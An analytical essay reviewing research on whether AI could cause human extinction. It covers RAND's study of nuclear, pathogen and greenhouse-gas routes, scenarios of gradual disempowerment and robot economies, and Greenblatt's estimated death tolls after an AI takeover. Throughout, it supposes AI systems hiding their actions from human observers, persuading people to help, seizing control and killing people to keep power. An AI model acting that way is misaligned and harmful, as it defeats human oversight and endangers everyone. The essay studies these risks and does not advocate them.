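RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors.

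Vermeer and colleagues examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They think humanity would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland.

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, the disease would have to kill more than 99.99995 per cent. The team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether this was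 a likely extinction risk, and did not rule it out.

The climate route came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Factories can make greenhouse gases that are much stronger than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth cool enough for humans. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles.

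Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without people. Present systems would not meet the last requirement.

Vermeer writes that none of these extinctions could happen by accident, though he accepts that developers might build an AI with all four capabilities without meaning to. If he is right, the comparison with habitat destruction fails, because no one had to intend the extinction of the snail on Bukit Panching.

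RAND's finding that extinction would require intent covers only the routes it examined, which did not include using up land and energy. The reason for requiring intent also differs between routes. An AI could hardly track down every isolated village by accident, but greenhouse gases would heat the planet just as much if factories leaked them as waste. According to the passage of the report that The Sociable summarises, the producer of the gases would have to intend extinction because it would have to hide production from human observers. It would need to hide production only if people could still stop it. RAND's conclusion about climate therefore assumes that human control still works, which contradicts the last premise of the habitat-destruction model.

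The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objects that an AI could defeat humanity without killing everyone. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in this way could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next. The Observatory also criticizes RAND for considering only three ways of killing everyone, but it doesn't describe a fourth, and a commenter on the post asks for one.

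The point about control seems right. It also supports the habitat-destruction model, because a conquered population could lose its farmland even if the conqueror did not want anyone to die.

### Solar panels in place of crops

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a way that an omnicide, an event that kills all or almost all humans, could happen without a conquest. The paper classifies omnicides by who, if anyone, intended to kill. States, other institutions, individuals or AI itself may have intended it, or the omnicide may be unintentional.

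The unintentional scenario begins with language models that handle business correspondence and cheap humanoid robots that people come to regard as friends. Some countries give robots legal rights. In 2030, fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, with a pledge to donate their earnings to charity. Robots soon do most of the world's producing and buying. Some AI systems hold elected office, and humans become a minority of voters.

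Then, in one region after another, it becomes more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels than to grow food on it. In some places industry also releases pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines. People protest, but they have no economic or political power. Within a few years of the end of farming, most of the remaining people die of hunger or other side effects of the machine economy.

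Up to this point, the story closely resembles the quarrying of the hill in Pahang, in that people lose what they live on because someone has a more profitable use for it. But a few humans also try to regain control by force, and the machines kill them "as pests". This part of the story is a case of rivalry and resembles the baker trapping mice.

The killings make the label "unintentional" less certain. Under Critch and Tsimerman's own rule, an omnicide counts as intentional if someone meant to kill only part of the population and nearly everyone died as a result. Most people in this scenario starve, so the label is correct if the rebels would have lost anyway. If the solar panels stayed on the fields only because the rebels were killed, the omnicide was intentional under that rule.

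The weakest step comes much earlier, when people give the vote to so many robots that humans become a minority of voters. Factories can produce robots far faster than humans have children, so even a parliament fond of robots would have an obvious reason to refuse or limit their votes. It is also strange that robots that have promised their earnings to charity do not feed anybody. The end of farming alone would probably leave some people alive, so the omnicide would become an extinction only if the machines kept spreading.

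### Losing land through the market

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well largely because they could not run without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so firms need people as workers and as customers. If AI systems could do nearly all the work for less, firms would need people much less, and so would governments that relied on taxing AI profits. This scenario requires neither robot voters nor an AI that seeks power.

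Each firm would have a reason to go along with this, because a company that insisted on human managers would make slower and worse decisions than its competitors. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs that machines were about to take, which would leave employers even more dependent on the machines.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their share of the economy shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the absolute case, AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on.

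An invented example shows how people could lose land while growing richer. Humans start with all of the world's income and spend a tenth of it to rent all 100 units of land. The economy then grows twentyfold, but human income only doubles, and AI firms receive the remaining nine-tenths of the total. If humans and AI firms each spend a tenth of their income on land, rents rise twentyfold and humans can afford only 10 units.

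If they gave up everything else and spent their whole income on land, they would get about 53 units. But if the AI firms' income then rose another hundredfold while human income stayed the same, spending it all would get them only about one unit.

The example leaves out who owns the land, which is the weakest point in the path to extinction. People own nearly all land now, directly or through their governments, so higher rents would ruin tenants but enrich owners. A farmer who ate from her own fields could refuse to sell at any price. The market alone could end humanity only if every owner sold. Otherwise, someone would have to tax the owners off their land or seize it. Kulveit and colleagues note that states have seized property before, and they expect people without economic power to lose their influence over the law as well. Whether this path ends in extinction therefore depends on what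 governments do once they no longer need their citizens.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional. It traces a path from lost jobs to people being unable to afford what they need to survive, but does not extend that path to extinction.

People would presumably notice that they were becoming poor and powerless, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing might not be enough to stop it, because the losses would reinforce each other. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that profited from AI would use their money to influence both the state and public opinion, and succeeding would make them richer still.

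Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios leave out half of what usually happens, because in them each change always makes the next one worse and nothing counteracts it. He compares people's likely reaction to a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their savings and so cause the failure, whether or not the bank was in trouble. People will likewise act on what they expect AI to do, and may organise against it long before it has taken their jobs. He calls an upheaval that starts this way a "social singularity".

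This is a good objection to the idea that humanity would drift into extinction without a struggle, but people might still lose the struggle. Conflict would also make humans and AI rivals, so the deaths that followed would be harder to call incidental.

### Deaths during and after a takeover

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes that AI systems have already taken over and asks how many people would then die. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

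He separates three causes of death. AI systems might kill people during the takeover, or soon afterwards, because doing so helped them gain or keep power. They might kill people as a by-product of industrial expansion. Or they might want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounted to killing them. The table gives his guesses, all of which assume a takeover.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths more generally |
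|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| Gaining or keeping power | 5%, if expansion has not caused extinction | about 25% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| All causes | about 25% | about half of all people die on average |

The figures for industrial expansion depend on how likely AI systems are to have some reason to spare people. Greenblatt puts the chance that they have at least a slight reason, which could include payment from someone else, at 85 per cent, and the chance that a slight reason would not be enough at 20 per cent. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, so people have a roughly 70 per cent chance of surviving the expansion for this reason. He raises that a little because some AIs might care a great deal (30 per cent) and others might not want to expand quickly.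 That leaves a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of people.

A commenter on the notes accepts this reasoning but puts the probability of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 15 per cent instead of 85 lowers the resulting chance from roughly 70 per cent to 12, so the result depends almost entirely on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

On Greenblatt's figures, industrial expansion is the most likely way for a takeover to end in extinction, accounting for 15 of the 25 percentage points. This supports the habitat-destruction model, although the AI systems would already have beaten humans as rivals. The figures assume a takeover and don't estimate how likely one is. If the chance of a takeover were 10 per cent, the chance of extinction from one would be 2.5 per cent, including 1.5 per cent from industrial expansion.

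One objection is that people would fight with everything they had if an AI's industry were making the planet unlivable. Either they would win early or the AI would kill them to end the resistance. Expansion could kill a passive population only if the AI had first disarmed humanity almost at once and without much bloodshed. Few AIs would care enough about people to choose a gentle takeover over an easier and deadlier one, but not enough to move them out of the way afterwards.

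Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep most patients alive during an epidemic until the beds run out, and then deaths rise steeply. If armies, power grids and food supplies behaved in the same way, a conflict with AI would probably kill either relatively few people or almost everyone. Greenblatt's estimate that half of humanity would die is an average over very different outcomes, so it is consistent with this, though his guesses leave some room for outcomes in between.

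The objection is strong against a sudden takeover by an AI that people recognise as an enemy. It is weaker if people have lost their influence over decades, since they might have little means of resisting by the time they lost their farmland. An AI could also take over gently without caring about people. Greenblatt notes that it might kill fewer of them because it needed human allies for a time. A rapid build-up of waste heat could also become deadly within a few years of becoming noticeable.

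### Humans as the makers of a rival AI

Even an AI that had won and did not fear human weapons might be unable to ignore people. Soares has argued that humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first for everything it wanted.

This raises the estimated loss to an AI from sparing people, which earlier came to less than a billionth of its eventual resources. Suppose humans, if left alone, had a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival that took half of those resources. The AI's expected loss from that risk would be half a millionth of its resources, or 500 billionths. An AI that cared about people just enough to accept the smaller loss might not accept the larger one.

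Killing people for this reason would be rivalry, more like the bounties on the thylacine than the destruction of a hill where a snail lives.

The argument explains the end of industrial civilisation better than it explains human extinction. It does not show that the AI would have to kill anyone, because the AI could dismantle the chip factories and data centres and watch for new ones. That might be easy for an AI in full control, and people would survive as they did before computers. The argument also gives the AI little reason to pursue the last survivors, because a few thousand people with stone tools could not build a superintelligence for a very long time.

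An AI has the strongest reason to kill people when it is only slightly stronger than its opponents. Greenblatt expects less powerful AIs to kill more people in a takeover, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without doing so. An AI too powerful for people to threaten would have little reason to fight them, and the danger would come mainly from what it built. So whether extinction would be a side effect may depend less on the AI's goals than on how far ahead of humanity it was when they came into conflict.

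### Extinction rates as a starting estimate

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses historical frequencies instead of scenarios. It examines groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, and how often they ended in catastrophe. Forecasters call such a group a reference class and use its average as a prior, an estimate to start from and adjust. The table shows the results for human extinction over the first 50 years of superhuman AI.

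| Reference class | Range of estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that faced a newly capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61 to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

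One entry must be wrong, because the geometric mean for AI systems so far is higher than the highest estimate in its class.

Arithmetic and geometric means can give very different answers. For estimates of 1 per cent and 0.0001 per cent, the arithmetic mean is about 0.5 per cent and the geometric mean is 0.01 per cent. The largest estimate largely determines the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean gives equal influence to an estimate that is a hundred times too high and one that is a hundred times too low. Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff gets an average of about 4 per cent with the arithmetic mean and 0.03 per cent with the geometric mean. Individual ways of combining the classes give results from one in 10,000 to one in six.

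Freitas-Groff weights the averages, starting from equal weights, then giving less to estimates that largely repeat each other and more to a class that seems clearly more relevant. The species class gets the most weight, followed by the other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids and biological weapons. The case for weighting the species class so heavily is that people already use the comparison informally, and that most arguments about AI risk concern intelligence in general, so they ought to apply to clever animals too.

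Freitas-Groff's first estimate in the species class is 50 per cent, because about half of large animal species disappeared shortly after people arrived. Freitas-Groff also divides this by eight, the number of great ape species, because no great ape other than humans is known to have caused an extinction. That gives 6.25 per cent. Dividing by 450, the number of primate species, gives 0.11 per cent. Other estimates in the class come from invasive species. For example, each mammal predator that people introduce to an island adds about 0.6 percentage points to a bird species' chance of extinction.

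Dividing by eight treats superhuman AI as no more likely to resemble humans than to resemble orangutans. That may be fair to someone who doubts that intelligence explains what humans did, but anyone convinced by the second-species argument will consider the other apes irrelevant, and anyone who rejects it will not use the 50 per cent at all. Most of the class's enormous range comes from the choice of whether to divide by eight, not from uncertainty about how many animals died out.

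Freitas-Groff acknowledges that disease, predation and overharvesting may have nothing to do with AI, but sets the difference aside because all of them are cases of a species using its surroundings without regard to its neighbours, and because many people already treat the record as informative even though the details differ. This seems hasty. If large animals died out mainly because people hunted them, as their sizes suggest, then the 50 per cent figure measures how often people wipe out animals that are good to eat. The figure for rats and cats on islands measures something else, and neither is the proportion that the habitat-destruction model needs.

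The study's other result looks more robust. The same method suggests that superhuman AI would end up controlling about 16 to 26 per cent of the resources that people could otherwise use, several times the highest average for extinction. Most species that have lost habitat to people are still alive, so a prior built partly on their history would be expected to give a higher figure for lost resources than for extinction.

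### Demands for a mechanism

Some critics think past extinctions should not count as evidence about AI at all. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in Noema in 2023 that one species has driven another to extinction by competing for its resources, by hunting or consuming too many of its members, or by changing its environment. They said none of these applies to current AI.

That is true of current AI. But Richards and colleagues were responding to writers who were nearly all discussing future systems, for which the mechanisms are not hard to find. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, robots compete for farmland and pollute what is left. Kulveit and colleagues describe competition for land and energy.

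The absence of a precedent is also weaker evidence than it sounds. *Extinction of the human species* observes that human extinction from any cause would require something that has been very improbable in the past or has never happened. The snails of Bukit Panching had no earlier experience of the cement production that destroyed their habitat. The lack of a precedent does count against applying a percentage from the history of extinction to AI.

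The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made a related complaint in the same year. He found arguments for human extinction by AI frustratingly vague. He objected that saying humans have driven less intelligent species to extinction does not describe how AI would end humanity.

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their scenarios largely to answer people who ask "But how?", and the RAND report describes a concrete path involving greenhouse gases. A detailed scenario can still be very improbable, since each added step could fail, and both accounts have at least one step that looks doubtful.

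A common reply to Ng is that we shouldn't expect to know the path to extinction, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat them. That is reasonable if the AI is trying to beat us, but in the habitat-destruction model it need not be an opponent. An indifferent AI would have no reason to hide what it was doing. Its mines, factories and solar farms would be in plain view, and we should be able to say roughly how much land, heat or pollution would be fatal and why people could not stop it in time. Ng's demand for a path is therefore fairer to make of this model than of the claim that an AI might outwit humanity.
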